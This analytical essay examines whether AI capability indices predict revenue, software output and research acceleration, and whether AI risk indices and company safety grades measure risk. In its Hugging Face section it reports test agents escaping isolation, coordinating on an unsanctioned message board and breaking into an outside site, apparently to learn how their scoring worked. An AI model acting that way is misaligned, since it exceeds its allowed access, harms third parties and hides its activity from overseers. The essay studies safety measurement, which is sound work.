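| Release window | Index scores | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 138, 140, 142 | 11, 8, 11 |
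| Early 2026 | 153, 155, 157 | 31, 28, 31 |

The correlation between the index and finished jobs is 0.97 across all six models but zero within each window. The index doesn't help a firm choose among the three newer models, because the highest and lowest scorers finish the same number of jobs.

Comparing only models from one release window removes the trend, but it also narrows the range of scores, which weakens even a real correlation. If an index correlates at 0.8 with some outcome across models whose scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the same slope and noise give a correlation of 0.32 among models whose scores have a standard deviation of 3. An analyst would need about 75 models to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation. Errors in the index scores weaken it further, so a low correlation within one window doesn't prove that an index is useless.

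An industry's revenue has only one value at each date, so there are no models of the same age to compare. The usual remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. If the index drives revenue, revenue should grow unusually fast when the index rises unusually fast, or soon after.

### Tenfold revenue for every 15 points

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a rule of thumb in August 2026 that ties the ECI to money. So far, the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points:

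$$R = R_0 \times 10^{(\mathrm{ECI} - \mathrm{ECI}_0)/15}$$

The group uses this curve to forecast when AI will automate coding. It extrapolates revenue and guesses how much a company will be earning by the time it would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.

The rule has little data behind it, because the industry has only had large revenues for about three years. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion that August. The best ECI scores at those dates were about 126.2 (GPT-4), 142.7 (OpenAI's o1), 153 (Gemini 3 Pro) and 161. Applying the rule to these scores gives:

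| Period | Rise in the best ECI score | Growth the rule implies | Combined revenue growth | Leading company's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 16.5 | 12.6× | 3.1× | at least 2.6× |
| 2025 | 10.3 | 4.9× | 4.6× | 3.8× |
| January to August 2026 | 8 | 3.4× | 3.5× | 3.1× |

The last column uses OpenAI's revenue up to the start of 2026 and Anthropic's $65 billion after that. OpenAI's revenue is the combined figure minus Anthropic's. The scores come from different editions of the ECI, and a one-point error changes the implied growth by about 17%.

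From the start of 2025, the rule fits combined revenue closely. The index rose by 18.3 points, which implies 16.6-fold growth, and revenue grew 16.2-fold. The rule fits the leading company's revenue less well, even though that is what it is about, and it fails for 2024. Part of that failure is due to timing, because o1 came out two weeks before the end of the year. But even if we stop at o1-mini, the best model of that autumn with a score of 136.6, the rule implies that revenue should have grown fivefold.

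The good fit since 2025 is also weak evidence that the index predicts any better than the date alone. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, so an exponential function of the index is almost the same curve as an exponential function of time. The AI Futures Project puts the current pace at 15 points a year. At that pace, growing tenfold per 15 points means growing tenfold a year, which is how fast Anthropic's revenue has been growing.

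The two curves diverge only when the index changes speed, which happens once in the table. The best score rose fastest in 2024, when revenue grew most slowly. A one-year lag in revenue doesn't explain this, because the index slowed in 2025 and revenue growth sped up in 2026, to an annual rate of 7.5 times. Three periods are too few to establish that the relationship is negative, but they don't support the idea that a faster-rising index leads to faster revenue growth.

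The AI Futures Project uses the index because a curve based on capability, unlike a time trend, can account for a slowdown in data-centre construction or a speed-up from automated research. That is a good reason if capability drives revenue. The group doesn't fully trust the rule either. Its median estimate for current revenue growth is fivefold to sevenfold a year, since it expects growth to slow soon. With the index rising by 15 points a year, this amounts to tenfold revenue per 18 to 21 points.

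The group also forecasts the same coding milestone from time horizons and from estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and finds it somewhat encouraging that all three methods give similar dates. But the three forecasts share much of the same model, the same forecasters chose the parameters for each, and none can be checked against the outcome yet.

### What else moves revenue

In mid-2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were about one ECI point apart. Yet Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about sevenfold in the first seven months of the year, from $9 billion to $65 billion, while OpenAI's roughly doubled, from about $21 billion to just over $40 billion.

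You and Bye suggest that coding agents passed a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, when they became good enough for many more customers to pay for them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 similarly lifted OpenAI's revenue from $28 million in 2022 to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. If revenue jumps at thresholds like these, a smooth curve fitted to the data between jumps will miss the next one. A general index is also the wrong measure for finding a threshold in coding, because it averages over subjects that these customers may not care about.

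Some of the difference comes from accounting. When customers buy access through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share, so the two companies could report different revenue for the same sales.

The AI Futures Project names two drivers that its rule omits: the share of computing power a developer uses for *inference* (running finished models for customers rather than training new ones) and the profit margin on inference. If a developer raised that share from 40% to 60% and sold all the extra capacity at the same price, its revenue would rise by half with no change in its models. Under the rule, the same growth would require a gain of 2.6 ECI points. A chip shortage could also hold revenue down while the index rises.

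Customers also take time to adopt what already exists. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. They distinguish this *diffusion* from progress in the models, and note that long-run growth depends on whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption. To separate the two, an analyst could track revenue from a single model while its developer keeps the model and its price unchanged. Any growth would have to come from diffusion or extra supply, because the model's capability is fixed.

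### From code written to software used

Revenue measures what customers spend on AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) instead measures what software developers produced with it. The study combines public records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. It covers more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task alone.

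Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been about equally active in the same week a year earlier. Developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately, so they would make a poor comparison group. The two groups had similar trends before adoption, and the researchers ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. The estimates are still observational, and developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to start a big project.

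The next table shows output after adopting all three kinds of tool, relative to what it would have been without them. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes, a *pull request* is a submission of changes for other developers to review and merge into the project, and a *release* is a packaged version for people to use.

| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
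| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

How useful AI looks depends on which stage of software development one measures. AI increased commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Each generation of tools also increased the amount of code written more than the number of releases. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while agents that work alongside developers raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

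Demirer and colleagues explain the narrowing by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing pull requests. They estimate how easily AI output can substitute for that work, and get an elasticity of 0.25, which is very low. In the family of means that Fourati applied to the AGI score, this corresponds to an exponent of $p = 1 - 1/0.25 = -3$, stricter than the harmonic mean. Take a single stage that gives AI output and human effort equal weight:

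$$\text{output} = \left(\frac{\text{AI}^{-3} + \text{human}^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If human effort stays at 1, doubling the AI part raises output by 21% and increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%. Any further increase would add less than half a percentage point. The paper's model links several such stages, so its exact figures differ, but the logic is the same. Capability indices leave out review capacity, which also drives outcomes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review also became the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

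More software releases don't necessarily lead to more use, because people have to want the software. Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has increased sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and mildly on Google Play, with little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or number of ratings, didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users.

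The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to discover them, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses. If coding agents are mostly useful for such software, their main benefit wouldn't show up in an app store.

The evidence for whole firms is thinner. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, reports that OpenAI's research on its business customers showed no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee. Comparing firms in the same period avoids the problem of shared trends, but firms differ in revenue per employee for many reasons besides AI. They can also all buy the same models, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of AI use rather than the effect of a higher index score. A firm may also use AI heavily without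 reorganising its work around it, and the time it saves becomes profit only if it sells more or spends less.

Researchers could adapt Demirer and colleagues' method to test an index directly by recording which model each developer used and when they switched to a better one. If the index captures something useful, switching to a model that scores ten points higher should raise releases more than switching to one that scores two points higher. Because many developers switch at different times, the comparison could account for changes over time that affect all of them. The gains that Demirer and colleagues measured track the timing of major model launches, which hints at such a link at the start of the chain from capability to outcomes.

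### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

Many forecasters care most about AI's effect on AI research, because faster research would make everything else happen sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the developers. In September 2026, the company introduced its own index for this purpose, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index.

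The index rates the company's research and engineering tasks on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels (AL). According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, but no area had reached AL5.

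Steady progress can produce a jump as sharp as the one from 1% to 26%. Suppose the difficulty of handing over tasks follows a normal distribution, and Claude leads every task below a certain difficulty. Moving from 1% to 26% then means this cut-off has risen by 1.7 standard deviations. Another rise of the same size would take the share to 85%, and one more would take it to nearly 100%. The share changes fastest when the cut-off is near average difficulty, because tasks are most concentrated there.

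The share also says little about speed. Suppose a project's tasks have to follow one another, and the index percentages are shares of the time they used to take. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the project would finish 1.35 times as fast. The result depends much more on the work at AL3, which made up at least 64% of the total in August:

| Speed-up at AL4 | Speed-up at AL3 | Other work | Whole project |
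|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.2× | none | 1.5× |
| 10× | 2× | none | 2.2× |

Both rows fit the same index values.

An index that counts hours or the number of tasks also gives almost no weight to some important decisions. Deciding which experiment to run, for example, may take a researcher ten minutes and determine what a team does for a month. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of the tasks involved in AI research, which would at least let different companies describe their automation in the same terms.

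### Has the research sped up?

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this point. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) METR then spent 11 weeks examining the question with access to Anthropic's internal data.

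METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more definite about a speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the faster rise, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

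Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Anthropic's own figure had been at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later one, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that with only the public models, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Outsiders can't examine most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

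The measure of progress here is a capability index. Whether its slope has doubled depends on how the scale spaces scores and which tests are included, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's result therefore links automated research to faster-rising scores, but it doesn't show that the usefulness of the resulting models has grown twice as fast.

Other figures from Anthropic have grown far more than the pace of its scores has. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) reports the figures for code and internal use, which come from the company's stock-market filing.

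| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of Claude, at list prices | January to September 2026 | more than 250× |
| Code added per engineer per day | 2024 average to July–September 2026 | more than 45× |
| Productivity with the best internal model, by staff's own estimate | Autumn 2026 | about 12× |
| Yearly rise in the internal ECI | Before and after October 2025 | 1.9× |

Although the periods differ, the gains follow a similar order to those Demirer and colleagues found, largest in activity and smallest in the final result. The staff estimates are the least reliable figures in the table because they come from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. The AI Futures Project uses two of Anthropic's surveys to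 estimate that AI's boost to coding speed rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. But the first figure is a median among the 30 heaviest users of Claude's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so some of the rise may come from the change in method.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends partly on what counts as AI's contribution. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, short of a doubling. Applying 80% to both ends of METR's interval gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that "it's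 hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

So a 26-fold rise in the automation index can be consistent with a pace that has, at most, roughly doubled. Most of the gap exists because the two figures measure different things, since one measures who does the work and the other measures how fast scores rise. Bottlenecks probably account for some of the rest. McCandlish summarizes METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and a project can't move faster than those contributions allow.

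Scores began to rise faster around October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of the work the following February, so the dates fit poorly with a simple lag in which automation comes first and faster progress follows. METR thinks factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025, and AI that collaborated without leading may also have helped. A forecaster who waited for the "leads" share to rise before predicting an acceleration would have been several months late.

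## Do AI risk indices measure risk?

Researchers can check capability indices against revenue or finished software, since there is plenty of both. A risk index is meant to measure harm, but the harms its readers fear most have been rare or have never happened. With so little to check it against, the index has to be judged largely on whether its components and the rule for combining them match how harm occurs.

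### Capability, safeguards and exposure

Suppose someone tries to use an AI system to break into a hospital's computers. The attempt succeeds only if the system is capable enough, its safeguards fail, and the hospital has a weakness that the attack can exploit. If each of these is a probability that takes the earlier ones as given, the chance of harm is their product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capable}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail}) \times P(\text{exposed})$$

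| | Capability | Safeguard failure | Exposure | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| System B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The two systems have the same average, though an attempt with System B is nearly three times as likely to succeed. The average also rises much less than the risk when a safeguard breaks. If System A's safeguards fail completely, its average rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while the risk rises tenfold, to 0.45.

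Total harm also depends on the number of attempts and the damage each one does, so a popular system can do more harm than a less safe one that few people use. If attackers make 1,000 attempts with System A and 100 with System B, they should succeed about 45 times with A and 12 or 13 times with B.

Multiplying the average values of an index's components gives the wrong answer if the components rise and fall together. If half of all attackers are experts, the system's capability might be 0.9 for them, with safeguards failing half the time. For the other half, who are novices, both figures might be 0.1. Average capability is then 0.5 and the average failure rate is 0.3, which multiply to 0.15. The true figure is 0.23, the average of 0.45 for experts and 0.01 for novices.

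*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes thresholds based on the likelihood and severity of harm as the only kind that measures risk directly. It adds that these thresholds are hard to apply reliably because the estimates are so uncertain. Developers have mostly settled on a capability threshold instead, asking whether a model would give non-experts serious help with biological weapons.

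### Scores for models

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, publishes a Risk Index on its AI Dashboard. The index averages each model's results on six tests, on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the tests.

| Test | What raises the score | Closest part of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | Useful answers to biology questions with harmful uses | Capability and safeguards |
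| Agent Red Teaming | Giving way to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards | Safeguards |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Overconfidence on hard academic questions | Reliability |
| MASK | False answers under pressure | Tendency to misbehave |
| Machiavelli | Strategic deception in text-based scenarios | Tendency to misbehave |
| TextQuests Harm | Harmful actions in text adventure games | Tendency to misbehave |

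An AI system's tendency to misbehave determines how many times it attempts harm without a human attacker. None of the six tests covers exposure.

Each test has a weight of one sixth, so if a new model scores 30 points worse on the virology test and 30 points better on the overconfidence test, its Risk Index stays the same. Few people who worry about engineered viruses would think the better calibration makes up for the worse virology result.

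When the dashboard launched in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest Risk Index score, 33.6, and the Center called it the safest frontier model. Gemini 3 Pro came ninth. The Center ran all the tests itself, so the scores are at least comparable. But Claude Opus 4.5 also ranked near the top of the dashboard for capability, which the Risk Index mostly leaves out. Suppose an older model can carry out 30% of a set of harmful tasks and complies with 50% of requests for them, while a newer model can carry out 80% and complies with 30%. If risk is the product of the two rates, the newer model is riskier (0.24 compared with 0.15), even though it behaves better.

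Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, includes capability in its Risk Index. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began with models from 15 developers and covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score in each area. A higher capability score raises its Risk Index, and a higher safety score lowers it. Because the areas are scored separately, good chemical safeguards can't hide weak biological ones.

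According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which summarises the platform's first report, the indices reached record highs in 2025. The yearly increase was 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures track the highest score any model has reached so far, which can never fall. The GPT and Claude models kept low scores throughout. The maximum is a sensible measure for deliberate misuse, because attackers can choose the most dangerous model they have access to. It is less suited to accidents, which depend more on the models most people use.

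The choice of tests affects both halves of the index. Over the same year, the best score rose from 25 to 40 on one test of hacking skill and from 55 to 92 on another. On one set of harmful biology questions, 40% of models refused more than four fifths of the prompts, compared with only 15% of models on another set.

Concordia AI's platform lists the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. If risk rises with capability and falls with safety, the riskiest model is on this list however the two are weighted. Most of the listed models are reasoning models, which scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

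In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. A single total could have stayed level and hidden both trends. In August, the newsletter reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold, a far larger increase than anything in the first report. Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform three weeks earlier, so the increase reflects the models alone only if the older scores also come from version 2.0.

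### Safety tests that track capability

A test labelled as a safety test can also turn out to measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024), a Center for AI Safety study. They ran dozens of language models on standard capability benchmarks and used the first principal component of the results as each model's capability score. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's results correlated with that score.

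*Safetywashing* found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities. These benchmarks included ETHICS, which tests moral judgements, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores on these tests as progress in safety, which is the practice the paper's title refers to.

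There were important exceptions. Capability was weakly or negatively correlated with jailbreak resistance, bias, deception in the Machiavelli games, one measure of calibration, and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. More capable models were clearly more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

The correlations are across models, so they don't show what would happen if a developer improved one model's capability and changed nothing else. A correlation with capability also isn't always a fault in the test. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, scores on a good test of those mistakes should track capability. But the study undermines the use of such a test as evidence that safety research is working.

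Later work mostly supports the distinction. MASK, a 2025 benchmark, separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model contradicts the belief it otherwise states. On this benchmark, larger models were more accurate but not more honest. In Concordia AI's first report, only four models scored above 80 on MASK, and 30% scored below 50. The original problem remains, however, since Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy measure in BBQ, a bias benchmark, ranks models much as reasoning tests do.

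*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to the history of benchmarks, which researchers developed to encourage competition on technical tasks. Safety benchmarks are meant to reduce risk, but they usually have the same form.

The study advised developers of safety tests to look for measures that don't track capability. This makes sense for judging safety research, but an index made up only of such measures leaves out capability, which is one of the factors multiplied to get risk. The Center's own Risk Index is close to such an index, so it could fall year after year while risk rises.

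### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers instead of models. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains and gave it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded the companies in the domains they knew about, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains.

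| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI has dropped from C+ to C since the previous edition, but its score is only 0.02 below the boundary. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. If four experts graded each domain and their grades typically differed from the average by half a point, an overall score would have a standard error of about 0.1. That would be enough to account for the difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but probably not Anthropic's lead.

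The institute particularly emphasizes *existential safety*, which covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Yet this domain has the least influence on the ranking. Its effective weight, calculated from the published letter grades, is about 11%, compared with 20% for governance, because six of the nine companies got an F in it and the best grade was a D+. If Anthropic's grade in this domain fell from D+ to F (zero points), its overall grade would still be a C+.

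The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), an earlier score sheet, instead uses fixed weights to rate how well companies' safety frameworks identify risks. Known risks count for 40% of the score, open-ended searches for unknown risks for 20%, and other criteria for the rest.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks (40%) | 30% | 30% | 18% | 13% | 13% |
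| Unknown risks (20%) | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total for identifying risks | 28% | 27% | 17% | 33% | 5% |

Meta came first despite scoring 13% and zero on some criteria, so it must have scored about 70% on the rest. With fixed weights, anyone can find such a trade-off and object to it. An expert using their own judgment might avoid it, but outsiders couldn't check whether they had.

Most of the 2026 indicators are about safeguards or the organisation behind them, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers or pays people to find flaws in its systems. The index covers capability mainly through whether the company tests for it. Two companies with identical practices should therefore get identical grades even if one has a far more dangerous model. The institute's introduction uses Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, as its leading example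 of how capable AI has become, and Anthropic has the best grade. A company with a highly capable model can get the best grade, so the ranking doesn't order companies from least to most dangerous.

### What a company doesn't publish

The Future of Life Institute's company grades depend on public evidence, and the institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. Four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey. Not answering can lower a grade both because it leaves gaps in the evidence and because answering is one of the 37 indicators. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on another index, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. If companies publish less, grades based on public documents may fall even if the companies' practices don't change.

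Mushkani's *The AI Pluralism Index* (2026) scores how far the people affected by AI can influence its developers, and it handles missing evidence more explicitly. Each organisation gets a low score that counts unknown practices as absent, a middle score that ignores them, and a high score that counts them as present. The index measures governance, not risk, but this method would suit a risk index.

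In the pilot results, OpenAI had a middle score of 0.32, with evidence on about 40% of the indicators. Anthropic had 0.20, with evidence on about 28%. If the evidence were spread evenly over the index's four parts, the full ranges would be:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

OpenAI is ahead on known practices, but the unknown ones could easily reverse the ranking. A single score or letter grade does not show this uncertainty.

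Similarly, lowering a company's score for each incident it discloses gives it a reason not to disclose them. Mushkani's index doesn't penalise disclosed incidents and gives companies credit for publishing an analysis of what went wrong. The Future of Life Institute's new incident indicator covers both the record of harm and the company's response, and the experts decide how to balance them.

### A clock and a theory of power

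The business school IMD's AI Safety Clock expresses risk as minutes to midnight, where midnight means artificial general intelligence that nobody controls. IMD set the clock at 29 minutes in September 2024 and had moved it to 20 by September 2025. Its team tracks how sophisticated and autonomous AI systems are, how far they can act in the physical world, and what regulators are doing, then decides where to set the clock.

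The clock covers capability and, through regulation, something like safeguards. But a minute has no fixed meaning, so the move from 29 to 20 could represent a small or large increase in the chance of catastrophe. No event short of midnight could prove the reading wrong. The clock records a group's level of concern, which may be useful to readers who trust the group.

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues start instead by defining the concept, the first of the OECD's ten steps, before choosing indicators. They haven't produced any scores yet. They build on the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Power in this sense exists between two actors, so an index of it has to describe pairs.

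For each pair, Kim and colleagues would record A's resources, A's means of using them, which of B's actions A can affect, and how much A changes the probability of each. They would also record what A gives up to exert influence and what B gives up to comply. For example, a technology company might have money and computing power as resources, use research funding as its means, and affect a university's choice of research topics.

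Kim and colleagues suggest four groups (academia, civil society, technology companies and governments), which gives 12 one-way relationships and 72 entries to fill in. Splitting the technology group into ten companies would raise that to 156 relationships and 936 entries. They propose to settle the details with repeated anonymous surveys of experts from each group. They also warn that the entries may have no common unit, so they would publish profiles of each actor and relationship alongside any total.

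The design covers who is exposed to an AI developer's decisions and how easily they can refuse, which the other indices mostly leave out. However, it wouldn't be a risk index, because some differences in power are desirable. For example, Kim and colleagues want governments to have more say over regulation than companies do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were the likely source. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

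This account describes several conditions that contributed to the attack. A break-in also needs a weakness at the target. The table shows which of these conditions the three main indices cover.

| Condition | Center for AI Safety | Concordia AI | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at breaking into systems | No | Yes | Whether the company tests for it |
| Tendency to break rules | Partly, in text games | Partly, under loss of control | Whether the company tests for it |
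| Isolation that failed | No | No | Partly, under internal controls |
| Cooperation among many agents | No | No | No |
| Slow detection | No | No | Partly, under internal monitoring |
| Weakness at the target | No | No | No |

The model-level indices miss most of the list because they test one model at a time, while the attack depended on how OpenAI ran and watched hundreds of agents at once. A month earlier, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had argued that regular assessments of a whole company are a more promising way to judge the risks of misaligned AI than assessments of one model at its public release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, which an assessment at public release could easily miss.

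The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to covering the conditions, but its grades did not signal the harm that occurred in July. OpenAI had just ranked first in risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. More testing raises a company's grade in this domain, but that harm began in a test. The index's written recommendations were more useful than the grade. One was that OpenAI should evaluate the risks of using its models internally before that use becomes broad, rather than afterwards.

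A single incident can't show that an index is useless, and a list of conditions drawn up afterwards will always contain something the index left out. Finding the same omissions across many incidents would be stronger evidence.

The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide concern another kind of harm. The Future of Life Institute notes that families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google. It nevertheless gave both companies a C for current harms, the second-best grade after Anthropic's B-. Four of the nine indicators in that domain are benchmark results, and the institute concedes that benchmarks probably understate the scope of harm. Companies with more users should also expect more claims, even if their chatbots are equally safe per conversation, because total harm depends on the number of users. A grade for safety practices doesn't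 take that number into account.

### Setting weights without disasters

Jackson could estimate the weights for climate losses from 56 years of insurance data. No such record exists for AI catastrophes. If a kind of disaster has not happened in $T$ years, the highest yearly rate that is still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

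Ten years without a disaster rule out only rates above about one every three years. That record can't show whether an index should give jailbreaks twice as much weight as deception.

Smaller incidents are more common and could supply some of the missing data, but their causes may differ from those of larger ones. An index fitted to everyday chatbot failures could miss a coordinated attack, much as Jackson's model missed the largest storm losses.

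The alternative is to measure the parts of a risk separately and multiply them. Testers can try thousands of jailbreaks in a week, so they can estimate how often a safeguard fails without waiting for anyone to get hurt. But the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the tests match real attacks, and attackers look for whatever the testers missed. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) repeats that report's warning that pre-release tests don't always predict how systems behave in the real world.

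Errors also multiply. If each of three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in the worst case, and by about seven if the errors are independent. A risk index of this kind would have the right form but need very wide uncertainty ranges. It might still support comparisons between two models that face the same attackers and targets, because exposure would cancel out, along with many of the errors in estimating it.

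### Grades that are meant to change conduct

The best defence of company grades is that they were never meant to forecast harm. The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) lists among its aims promoting robust safety practices and transparency, and helping the public see through empty claims. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, has said he hopes for a "race to the top". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk.

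An index with this purpose needs evidence that companies change what they do because of the grades, and that those changes make harm less likely. It doesn't have to match the probability of disaster, just as a school inspection can improve teaching without predicting exam results.

The evidence for the first claim is mixed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the 2026 edition after publishing a fuller safety framework. But new laws in California, New York and the European Union were pushing companies to publish frameworks at the same time, so the grades may have had little influence on Meta's decision. xAI, which had answered the survey for every previous edition, stopped answering. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their systems became too dangerous. The highest overall score is 2.66, almost the same as the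 2.64 in an earlier edition with fewer indicators.

The second claim is harder to support because many of the indicators are scored on published documents. A company can publish a policy much faster than it can change how its engineers work. The institute itself found that public statements by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed from their commercial conduct, and it called stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice.

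Competition between companies can also raise scores only so far if they just copy each other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, about three times the median. To score higher, at least one company would have to do something that none of its competitors does yet.

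The institute added Mistral to the index in 2026, which allows a small test. If the grades influence conduct, Mistral's practices should now improve faster than those of similar companies the institute doesn't grade, and they should improve in areas the law doesn't already cover.

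## Why do national AI indices rank countries differently?

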